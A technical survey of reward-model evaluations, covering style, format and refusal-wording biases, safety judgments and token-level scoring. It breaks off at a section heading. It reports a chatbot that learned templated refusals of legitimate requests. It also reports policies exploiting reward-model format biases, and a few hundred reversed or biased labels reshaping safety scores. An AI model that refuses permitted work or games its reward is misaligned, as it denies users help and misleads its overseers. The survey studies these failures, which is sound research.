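The models trained on StackExchange and Chatbot Arena data had no reliable preference for refusals even when the styles matched, so style decided most comparisons where the styles differed. Style barely affected the model trained on HH-RLHF. The models shared a base model and type of head, so the training data must account for most of the difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of biased labels from that of a loss that exaggerates weak correlations, because the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels.

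The preferred style can also change with the domain. In chat, the Nectar model reached 74.5% in the easy condition and 15.9% in the hard one, so it favoured long, formatted answers. In mathematics, it reached 32.1% and 63.6%, so it favoured concise ones. A single bonus for length or Markdown, as in the worked example, can't describe such a model.

### Newer scores

Scalar reward models have improved a great deal since 2024. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports overall RM-Bench scores of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 82.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 75.4% for the larger INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) lists lower scores for two older models, 70.0% for an earlier Skywork model and 68.0% for InternLM2-7B-Reward.

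The overall score is the average of the three conditions, so a model with 92.8% must have a hard accuracy of at least 78.4%, even if it made no errors in the other two. This shows that a model that produces a single scalar score can get most hard comparisons right. The best model of 2024, with the same size and family of base model, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%. However, RM-Bench had been public for more than a year when the newer model appeared, and developers may have chosen training data with it in mind. The overall score also doesn't show how the remaining errors divide between safety and the other domains.

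Small differences between published scores mean little, because the original results gave the two safety subsets equal weight, whereas *Patterning in Practice* weights them by their number of examples. The hard condition is still used to test for bias, and *BiasReducer* (2026) applied it to five scalar reward models.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

RM-Bench treats Markdown as one style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested individual formats in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each format, they collected 200 responses that used it and made a copy of each with only that format removed. An unbiased reward model should prefer the original about half the time.

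| Format | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM prefers it | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| List | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Link | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | 59.5% | 28.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 55.0% |

Both models strongly preferred bold type but differed on links and emojis. FsfairX's preferences mostly matched how often each format appeared in the preferred responses in its training data, which suggests it learned them there. These tests control content more tightly than RM-Bench does, but they measure only how consistent a preference is. If bold type always added 0.01 to the score, the bolded response would win every comparison, but the bonus would almost never outweigh a factual error.

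To see how much biased data creates such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing the format from a training set, then added pairs that differed only in format. Without added pairs, the reward model preferred bold type 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time. Adding biased pairs equal to 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised these figures to 88.0% and 77.5%. For lists, adding just 0.14% raised the figure to 71.5%.

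The gradient from the first section helps explain why so few pairs suffice. The two hidden states in an ordinary pair differ in many features, but those in an added pair differ in little besides format. The updates from the added pairs therefore all go in nearly the same direction, and no other pairs in the training set counteract them. The experiment proves that biased labels are enough to create a format preference, but not that they caused the preferences of existing models.

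The bias also affected the policy's output. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs to choose among several responses from Llama-3-8B. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect on a starting model that rarely used bold type.

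| Policy | Responses with bold type | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Trained once on ranked responses | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Trained in three rounds, with new responses each time | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The second and third rows use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs, here the highest- and lowest-scoring of its own responses. Generating new responses during training gives the policy more chances to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The added pairs do not explain the whole increase. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained without them also made bold type and lists more common.

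They also tried to remove the format preferences with two heads, as ODIN did for length. The standard reward model preferred bold type 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With a separate head for format, these figures fell to 50.5% and 53.0%, while accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench hardly changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%. The model could therefore use the safety information in the hidden state without the format preference. Deleting all pairs with either format also removed the preferences, but discarded 57% of the training data and lowered safety accuracy to 75.5%.

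### Other kinds of misleading answers

Some wrong answers are attractive for reasons other than formatting. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, looked through the errors of several language models used as judges and identified six biases:

- length;
- concreteness, such as precise numbers and cited authorities;
- invented content when the prompt refers to a text that is missing;
- continuing a text in the prompt instead of following the instruction;
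- answering a question embedded in that text;
- familiar knowledge, such as the usual meaning of an idiom when the user asked for something else.

The test set has 80 cases, each with a correct answer and a wrong one that exploits one of these biases. FsfairX scored the correct answer higher in all the concreteness cases but in only 41.2% of the length cases. Each bias has 12 to 17 distinct cases, so one case can change a score by 6 to 8 percentage points.

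Park and colleagues then created 8,504 training pairs in which the rejected response was polished but wrong. They trained a new reward model on these and other pairs, and merged its weights with those of FsfairX. Accuracy on the length cases doubled to 82.4%, but accuracy on familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. Liu and colleagues found that the merged model's hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 18.6% to 39.3% in chat and from 93.0% to 97.5% on harmful requests, but fell from 37.6% to about 27% in code. Zhang and colleagues found that the preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

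Changing the data thus changed the biases even though the readout stayed the same, but not all of them changed in the intended direction. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected responses in the new pairs, so the model may have learned to give GPT-4's style lower scores rather than to detect errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples can introduce a bias in the opposite direction.

### Evidence that preferences survive rewording

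*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that reward models respond to meaning. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one response that meets a particular user's needs and one that ignores them, both written by Gemini-3-Flash. Scalar reward models given no information about the user picked the suitable response in 49% to 75% of pairs, depending on the model and topic.

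Three controls tested whether they did so by recognising stock phrases or a typical style. The responses in a pair shared much of their wording, scoring about 0.4 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. Suitable responses overlapped more with the description of the user's needs than unsuitable ones did (0.30 to 0.34 against 0.18 to 0.21). Simple classifiers given only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, identified the suitable response with 61% to 65% accuracy. When another language model rewrote every response with different vocabulary and syntax, the average accuracy of the six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

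The rewriting test is good evidence that the models don't rely on fixed phrases, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on style in general. The rewriting did not deliberately change length or formatting, the features that mattered most in RM-Bench. The style classifiers also did clearly better than chance, and several of the reward models were at most a few points more accurate than the classifiers. Even on the original responses, two of the models had average accuracies about six points lower in this test than in the main results, a larger difference than any the rewriting made.

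These results also do not contradict those from RM-Bench. In the worked example, the model ranks all the normal pairs correctly because the style bonuses cancel out. Ma and colleagues did not set style against content, so a reward model with a strong style bias could still choose mostly by content on their pairs.

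## Refusal wording and harmful content in safety judgments

Most safety tests for reward models, including RM-Bench's test on harmful requests, pair a refusal with a harmful answer. A reward model can pass them without detecting harm if it gives high scores to stock wording such as "I cannot help with that". A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to refuse harmless questions too. Testing with harmless requests that look dangerous helps reveal the problem, because refusing them is the worse response.

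### RewardBench's safety category

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presents RewardBench, whose safety category has 740 pairs. The chosen response refuses a harmful request in 490 of them and helpfully answers a harmless prompt that contains alarming words in the other 250. A model that always preferred the refusal would therefore rank 66% of the pairs correctly.

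The harmless prompts come from XSTest, an existing test for exaggerated caution, which also supplied 154 of the harmful ones. For each of its 450 prompts, Lambert and colleagues read the available responses and picked one compliant response and one refusal, dropping the 46 prompts that had no suitable pair. One harmless prompt is a question about how to describe an assassination in a novel. The chosen response contains ten writing tips, and the rejected one is a refusal to advise on violent acts.

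The table shows how often eight models preferred the refusal. The last two columns use XSTest prompts, and the ideal values are 100% for harmful prompts and 0% for harmless ones. A model that ignored the prompt would have the same value in both columns.

| Model | Kind | Dangerous requests | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 93.0% | 100.0% | 12.8% |
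| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 84.0% | 97.4% | 6.4% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Chatbot | 82.0% | 85.7% | 9.6% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Chatbot | 93.0% | 91.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Chatbot | 93.0% | 80.5% | 58.4% |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | Reward model | 39.0% | 61.0% | 9.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | Reward model | 18.0% | 66.2% | 5.2% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Chatbot | 25.0% | 51.3% | 7.6% |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and StableLM 2 do well on prompts that call for a refusal and badly on harmless ones. Qwen preferred the refusal in 80.5% of harmful XSTest pairs and 58.4% of harmless ones, a difference of only 22 percentage points. Its preference must therefore depend largely on something the harmful and harmless pairs share, which could be the wording of the refusals or the alarming words in the prompts. XSTest doesn't separate these two explanations.

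These two models are chatbots trained with direct preference optimisation and have no scalar head. RewardBench scores each of their responses by how much more likely preference training made it. The four dedicated reward models preferred the refusal in at most 12.8% of harmless pairs. When they failed, they usually preferred a harmful answer. UltraRM-13B, for example, preferred the refusal in only 18% of pairs with dangerous requests.

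Scalar heads may still be biased towards refusals. On RM-Bench, several of them often scored a needless refusal above a helpful answer when the refusal was longer or better formatted. XSTest doesn't vary style in this way. In the assassination example, the helpful answer is much longer than the refusal, so a model that only preferred length would rank the pair correctly.

Huo and colleagues' probe recovered almost no information about harm from UltraRM's final hidden state. But UltraRM scored refusals above the alternative far more often for harmful XSTest prompts than for harmless ones. Since its score comes from that hidden state, the state must contain some information about when a refusal is appropriate, even if the probe did not find it.

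Training data can considerably affect safety judgments. Two versions of the Zephyr chatbot differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The version trained on data with refusals removed had a safety accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 74.3% for the other.

These results date from 2024, and newer tests are harder. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model has to pick the correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) has 1,865 cases, including a safety subset, and several language models wrote the responses, which makes it harder to pass by recognising one model's style. In RewardBench's subsets of dangerous and offensive requests, by contrast, a single permissive chatbot wrote the harmful answers.

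*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether reward models' preferences hold up when the inputs change in realistic ways. Nearly all the models had safety weaknesses, and far more of these appeared on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. For InternLM2-20B-Reward, the total measured risk was several times higher on RewardBench 2. High accuracy on RM-Bench's harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a model's safety judgments are robust.

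### Estimating the separate effects of harmlessness and style

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used regression to estimate how much each of 19 features contributes to a text's score, using 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for these features. Two were target features, harmlessness and helpfulness, which the training was meant to instil. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might pick up by accident.

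They then fitted the following equation to the scores:

r(t) = α + Σ β_f × f(t) + ε

Here f(t) is 1 if text t has feature f and 0 otherwise, α captures the influence of the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The coefficient β_f, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, estimates how much the score rises when a text has the feature and all other labels stay the same.

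The comparison used two reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both were trained on three datasets about general quality, and one was also trained on HH-RLHF.

| | Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint of harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Imprint of eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Agreement with the human labels | 57% | 74% |

The first model gave harmless texts lower scores than harmful ones and gave eloquent texts higher scores. In the second model, which was trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness had more than twice the effect of eloquence. Refusal was also a labelled feature, so the figure of 2.09 compares texts that are alike in whether they refuse. This is evidence that the second model's scores reflected harmlessness itself and not just refusal wording.

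However, the estimate depends on the accuracy of the labels, and some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. The regression also can't adjust for features that are not on the list. The two reward models are small, with 435 million parameters. Their architecture, DeBERTa, lets every token attend to all the others and reads the score from the first token, so these models can show what a reward model learns from preference data, but not how well an end token gathers information.

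The second model still disagreed with the human labels on 26% of pairs, including 8% that the first model had ranked correctly. Many of these human labels may be unreliable. Preferences based on GPT-4 Turbo's helpfulness and harmlessness labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Its labels also showed no difference on the target features in 73% of all pairs.

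To test style more directly, Revel and colleagues had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning. They kept only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds of a correct ranking becoming wrong rose by a factor of 1.13. According to the paper's formula, the factor was 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive, although the paper's text attributes this figure to chosen responses.

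These effects are small. If rewriting normally overturned 10% of correct rankings, a factor of 1.13 would raise that to about 11%. Changes in eloquence had no detectable effect, despite its positive imprint in the regression, but with at most about 1,600 pairs, the rewriting test could have missed a modest effect. Refusals also remained refusals after rewriting, so the test covered tone but not the wording that matters most for safety scores.

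### Safety features inside a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features in the network itself. They trained reward models with scalar heads from Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. The 1B model scored 92.3% on RewardBench's safety category, about the same as the 92.2% that Lambert and colleagues reported for the much larger ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

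They analysed its hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

The input x is a hidden state with 2,048 numbers. The encoder turns it into 16,384 feature activations and keeps only the 64 largest, from which the decoder approximates x. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to respond to a recognisable topic or kind of wording. Shi and colleagues took the hidden states from the last token of each sentence, three quarters of the way through the network.

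To find the features that matter for safety, they added up each feature's activation over all chosen responses (A⁺) and all rejected ones (A⁻), and ranked features by the absolute value of

s = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of A⁺ + A⁻ over all features, keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. With C = 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores about 0.02. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that received the highest rating.

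The rating scale uses "unsafe content or refusal" as its example of the highest rating, so it doesn't separate harm from refusal wording. In one published example, feature 13679, which represents refusing to give illegal guidance, was much more active in a chosen refusal to help manipulate opinion polls than in the harmful alternative. In another, it was more active in a rejected refusal to explain how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon than in the chosen response. In these two examples, the feature's activity follows the refusal wording, whether or not annotators preferred the refusal.

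Another feature, 3389, covers refusals and text that discourages violence and hate speech. When Shi and colleagues multiplied its activation by five, the scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, but only 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The effect was specific to safety, but the feature combines refusals with other cautionary language, and the sample is small.

### How few labels determine the safety score

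Shi and colleagues also used the features to find the pairs from which the reward model learned most about safety. They reversed the labels of a small share of these pairs and retrained the model, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs for comparison. The table gives RewardBench accuracies for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Safety, selected pairs | Chat, selected pairs | Safety, random pairs | Chat, random pairs |
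|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| 1% | 79.7% | 89.1% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| 2.5% | 78.1% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 71.8% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 84.1% |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy by nine percentage points and left chat accuracy almost unchanged. Chat accuracy did not fall even when 5% were reversed. The larger model behaved similarly, and its safety accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.9% at 0.5% and to 75.1% at 5%. Removing the 4% of pairs that contributed least to safety produced a smaller gain, raising safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one.

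The results show that a few hundred labels can strongly affect what a reward model learns about safety, much as a few hundred biased pairs created a preference for bold type. They also show that safety accuracy can change while chat accuracy stays the same, so the two can't both come from one general preference for polished text.

These results don't show whether the model recognises harm. Reversing labels on pairs with clear refusals would lower safety accuracy whether the model had learned to detect harmful content or only that refusals are good. Separate accuracies for harmful and harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations, but Shi and colleagues report only the combined figure.

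### A chatbot that learned to refuse

A preference for refusal wording becomes more visible when a policy optimises the score. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three reward models for a chatbot that accepts images as well as text. All three used the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and read its final hidden layer, but they had different heads:

- The single-head model produces one score directly.
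- The sequential model first learns separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training then freezes these and fits a small network that combines them.
- The parallel model learns helpfulness, harmlessness and an overall score together.

GPT-4o supplied the training labels. It rated each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and chose how much each score should count for that request. A refusal without an explanation earned 0 for harmlessness, while one that explained the risk and suggested a safe alternative could earn 2.

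Wen and colleagues then trained the chatbot with each reward model. The table's first column of results shows the reward model's accuracy on pairs whose overall labels differ by at least 2 points. The win rates are against the starting chatbot on BeaverTails-V, a set of safety-related questions about images. Attack success is how often attempts to elicit harmful answers worked. The last column is the share of effective answers on SIUO, a test that penalises overly simple refusals.

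| Reward model | Accuracy | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Attack success | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting chatbot) | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 92.2% |
| Single head | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% | 46.7% |
| Sequential heads | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 95.8% |
| Parallel heads | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% | 95.2% |

The chatbot trained with the single-head reward model gave templated refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. This made attacks less successful, so a test that counted only harmful answers would have shown an improvement. But the share of effective answers halved, and the chatbot lost most comparisons with its starting version, even on harmlessness. The reward model had ranked 79.1% of the test pairs correctly, which gave little warning of how badly the chatbot would turn out.

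The parallel model avoided this failure while reading the same layer, so a score from the final hidden layer need not lead to templated refusals. The comparison does not isolate the number of heads, though. The parallel model also learned from separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which the single-head model never received. Wen and colleagues' proof that parallel training has a lower expected error relies on this extra information. In their notation, the information available to the parallel model is the sum of two parts:

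I(parallel) = I(single) + I(multi)

The second part comes from the additional labels. More heads without more labels would not provide it.

The sequential model also received the extra labels, but its policy barely improved on the starting chatbot, so the labels are not enough on their own. Its training froze the shared network before fitting the overall score, whereas the parallel model could adjust the network to all three scores at once. By the end of training, the two models' heads were therefore reading different hidden states, even though these came from the same layer. GPT-4o also judged the final answers, so part of the parallel model's advantage may come from learning GPT-4o's standards more closely.

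## What the end token adds to the tokens before it

Reading a standard reward model's score at every token, instead of only at the end token, mostly fails to show where in a response the model detects a danger or an error. The Bradley–Terry loss causes this failure. Nikulkov's standard models performed close to chance halfway through a response, although the first halves contained usable evidence.

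### Why scores at earlier tokens are incoherent

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on full responses can give partial responses any score. The loss compares two scores, each read at the end of a response, so two models with the same final scores have the same loss even if their scores differ at every earlier token. In an extreme case, a model could give a score of 0 at every token before the last and the right score at the last.

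The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network uses the same weights at every position, so some of what it learns for the end token could carry over to earlier ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It reports that partial and final scores from a DeBERTa reward model had a correlation of 0.51 after one block of tokens and 0.97 after three. But DeBERTa computes its score from the first token, so a shortened response is still scored at the position used in training. The test also pooled 50 prompts, so the correlation may partly reflect some prompts getting higher scores whatever the response.

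### Making each score predict the final one

Nikulkov calls his method temporally coherent reward modelling. The score at any token should equal the expected final score, given the text so far:

r_k = E[r_K | prompt, response up to token k]

Let r_k be the score at token k and r_K the score at the end token. Suppose 70% of the training responses with a certain opening, which ends at token k, finish with r_K = 2 and 30% finish with r_K = −3. Then r_k should be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. The right value of r_k depends on how responses usually continue, so it can change when a policy starts to write differently.

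Two penalties push the scores towards this condition. Both are sums over the tokens before the end token:

L_lookahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)²

L_smooth = Σ (r_k − r_(k+1))²

The first penalty pulls each score towards the expected final score, because the mean of a set of outcomes is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. The second does the same one step at a time and reduces jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. Training treats the later of two neighbouring scores as a constant, so that the earlier one moves towards it. The full loss adds 0.01 times the first penalty and 0.1 times the second to the Bradley–Terry loss, with both penalties applied to each response in a pair.

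The table compares standard models with coherent ones (standard → coherent). The first two result columns use held-out pairs from the training dataset, and the last uses the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Base model | Accuracy, full response | Accuracy, first half | RewardBench 2 safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.9% → 84.2% | 48.0% → 63.5% | 21.6% → 29.3% |
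| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 86.5% | 52.3% → 57.6% | 44.4% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% → 90.4% | 52.0% → 74.3% | 57.8% → 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.2% → 93.6% | 60.1% → 88.7% | 90.2% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% → 93.6% | 60.1% → 88.9% | 93.1% → 92.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 92.5% | 51.1% → 84.7% | 88.4% → 87.8% |

Scores from earlier tokens became far more predictive, but the final score hardly improved on the held-out pairs. If the final score had been missing much of the evidence in the earlier tokens, making those tokens more predictive should have improved it more. On RewardBench 2, safety improved substantially in the three smaller Qwen models, slightly in the 14B model, and not at all in the last two. Making earlier tokens predictive may therefore help a weak reward model, while the final scores of the stronger ones were already using most of the evidence in those tokens.

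The penalties have to stay small. With only the first penalty, at a weight of 0.01, the Llama model reached 77.9% accuracy on the first halves of responses and kept 92.7% on full responses. At a weight of 1, accuracy on full responses fell to 72.8%, because the scores had become too similar to separate good responses from bad ones.

Even in coherent models, the score often jumps at the end token. Nikulkov attributes this to the fact that only the end token marks the response as complete. Until it appears, the response could still add a correct fact or a false one. When the question was what the capital of Italy is, the coherent 32B model gave "Rome" the highest score. Continuing with a wrong nickname, "also known as The City of Love", lowered the score. A correct nickname also lowered it at first, but the score partly recovered once the phrase was complete.

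The expectation condition holds only approximately. The final score tended to be even higher when the partial score was high, and even lower when it was low. The partial scores were therefore less extreme than the evidence already in the text justified.

Other methods set different targets for partial responses. Rashid and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry loss to openings of every length and give each opening the label of its full response. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on partial responses, but uses a second reward model to filter out inconsistent pairs. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes using the score of the best possible completion as the target, which would be at least 2 in the example above, instead of 0.5. That target suits a search for good responses, but it would not show when an opening usually leads to a bad one.

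### Training on the openings of responses

If the first half of a response is so informative, a reward model might not need the rest for training. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every training pair to the same fraction of their length. They trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small chatbot model from Google, and tested them on RewardBench. These are the results for Skywork's preference data, the dataset that Nikulkov used:

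| RewardBench category | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Chat, hard | 70.4% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Safety | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Total | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |

The totals for full, 50% and 40% responses are nearly equal, but scores in individual categories changed a lot. At 40%, chat accuracy fell by about 10 points and reasoning accuracy rose by about 11. Safety accuracy fell by only two points even at 25%, but it fell further with two other datasets, from 74.2% to 67.6% with UltraFeedback and from 67.3% to 60.8% with RLHFlow's data.

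One explanation is that the quality of a response shows early. A direct answer often states its conclusion in the first sentence, and a refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words. Language models also build on what they have already written, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the response. Qi and colleagues tested whether the effect came only from machine-written text by repeating the experiment with SHP, a dataset of human-written responses. Total accuracy was 70.1% with full responses, 70.6% with the first half and 67.1% with the first quarter, so machine writing can't fully explain the effect.

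The other explanation is that reward models learn from early stylistic cues. Cutting each response to the same percentage of its length preserves the most familiar cue, relative length. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, keeping 40% of each leaves 160 and 80, so the first is still twice as long. Headings, bold type and a confident opening also remain. On UltraFeedback's truthfulness labels, accuracy fell only from 85% to 81% when the training data included just the first fifth of each response. False statements can appear anywhere in a response, so the opening must often have predicted truthfulness without containing the error.

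A result from Nikulkov also favours the second explanation. His coherent Llama model chose correctly from the first halves of responses 84.7% of the time, but scored only 23.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A model he trained with the same method on mathematical solutions labelled by their final answers scored 44.9. A model can therefore predict which response people prefer without being able to find the errors in it.

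Pairs with identical openings and different endings would separate the two explanations much better. For safety, stable accuracy is weak evidence either way, because the first words of a refusal are a stock phrase that also signals a safe response. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve test results while moving a model further from human values. Their experiment changes the training data but keeps the usual scoring method, so it shows where predictive cues appear in the data but doesn't measure how well an end token gathers evidence from a long response.

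### How much of the prompt reaches the score

A good reward model also has to use the prompt, because the same answer can suit one request and not another. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF and measured how the end token's attention was divided. In layers 25 to 28, 60% went to two special tokens, the one that opens the text and an earlier end token between the prompt and the response. The prompt and the response got about 20% each. In layers 5 to 8, the special tokens got 89%.

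These shares concern the end token. They do not show that the prompt was lost, because the special token after the prompt can attend to the whole prompt and may carry a summary of it. Removing or changing the prompt gives stronger evidence of whether it was lost.

When Dou and colleagues hid the first 90% of the prompt, which often included earlier turns of a conversation, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.5%. With 97% hidden, it was 61.8%, still well above chance. The model could evidently rank many pairs from the responses alone. However, the last 10% of a prompt often contains the user's latest question. The passages that GPT-4o labelled as relevant cluster towards the end of HH-RLHF prompts, so a model trained on this data gains little from using earlier text.

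They then edited conversations so that a good answer became unsuitable. In one, a user asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and the reward model gave 3.06 to an answer about meal preparation and balanced nutrition. After the edit, the user asked for ways to reduce their environmental impact. The same answer no longer addressed the question but still scored 2.91.

In another case, the response recommended gaming laptops to a user who wanted a laptop for office work. Deleting the mention of office work from the last question raised the response's score from 1.52 to 2.36, although the user had stated the same need earlier in the conversation. The score largely reflected the latest question rather than the earlier turn. These examples are hand-picked, but in a larger test, the model failed to switch its preference in 81% of pairs where a change of scenario should have reversed it.

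The training pairs are a plausible cause. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so any feature that distinguishes good responses in general can predict the label without the prompt. *RRM* (2024) argues that ordinary training can't always distinguish such a feature from a real preference.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the question changed mathematics reward models' scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps. When the models chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.1% without the question and 66.5% with it. Yet replacing the numbers in the question changed scores considerably. The models therefore used the question when it was present, probably by comparing it with the solution, but the solution often repeats enough of the problem to be scored alone. Deleting the last half of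 the steps tended to change scores more than deleting the first half, so early text does not dominate the scores of every reward model.

A newer model's scores depend on the prompt even where they arguably shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored an identical response higher when the prompt described a white or male user. The score also rose by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender when a response was paired with the prompt it was written for. Since the response was the same, information from the prompt must have affected the score.

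### Two ways to retrain attention

Dou and colleagues propose AttnRM, which adds two terms to the usual loss. They first split each long prompt into ten equal segments, and GPT-4o marks those that matter for judging the responses. Training then minimises

L = L_BT − a × Z + b × J

where Z is the average strength of the end token's attention to the marked segments, J is how unevenly it spreads over their tokens, and a and b are positive weights. Without J, the model could raise Z by concentrating on a few tokens.

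In the diet example, AttnRM lowered the score from 2.89 to 1.57 after the edit. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%, but the effect on policies was larger. In summarization, where quality depends heavily on the source text, GPT-4o preferred the AttnRM policy's summaries to the standard policy's by 62% to 29%. In dialogue, the margins were 38% to 22% for helpfulness and 36% to 20% for harmlessness.

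Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, blame the architecture instead. They argue that causal attention makes a reward model focus on later tokens, and that scoring the two responses separately prevents it from comparing their wording. The first argument doesn't quite fit the end token, which can attend to everything before it, but causal attention does prevent the response from affecting how the model represents the prompt's tokens.

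Zang and colleagues' method, Interaction Distillation, uses a DeBERTa model as a teacher. The teacher was trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and it reads both responses together with attention in both directions. For the reward model, they calculate what attention would look like without the causal restriction, both within and between responses. An extra loss pulls this simulated attention towards the teacher's. Training takes about 5% longer, and scoring needs no extra computation.

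With Llama 3 8B, average accuracy over six test categories rose from 66.5% to 69.9%, and RewardBench safety rose from 74.2% to 78.3%. Removing the part of the loss for attention within each response lowered policies' average win rate by 8.3 points, while removing the part for attention between responses lowered it by 2.4. Using a teacher without the sentence-comparison training lowered it by 5.4 points, so the gain depends on what the teacher has learned and not only on the extra loss.

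At inference, both repaired models still use causal attention and score each response separately, using only its end token. Because they improved without averaging over tokens, their gains are evidence that standard training had left the end token gathering less information from the response than it could. Neither repair shows how much information a single token must still miss.

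## How the score forms across the layers of two reward models

The end token's hidden state changes in every layer, and a standard reward model scores only the last version. If information about harm were present in the middle layers but lost in later ones, the score could fail to reflect the harm, and a reward model that read several layers might recover that information. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for following the score from layer to layer and applies it to two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. Both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but their heads differ.

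### ArmoRM's 19 heads

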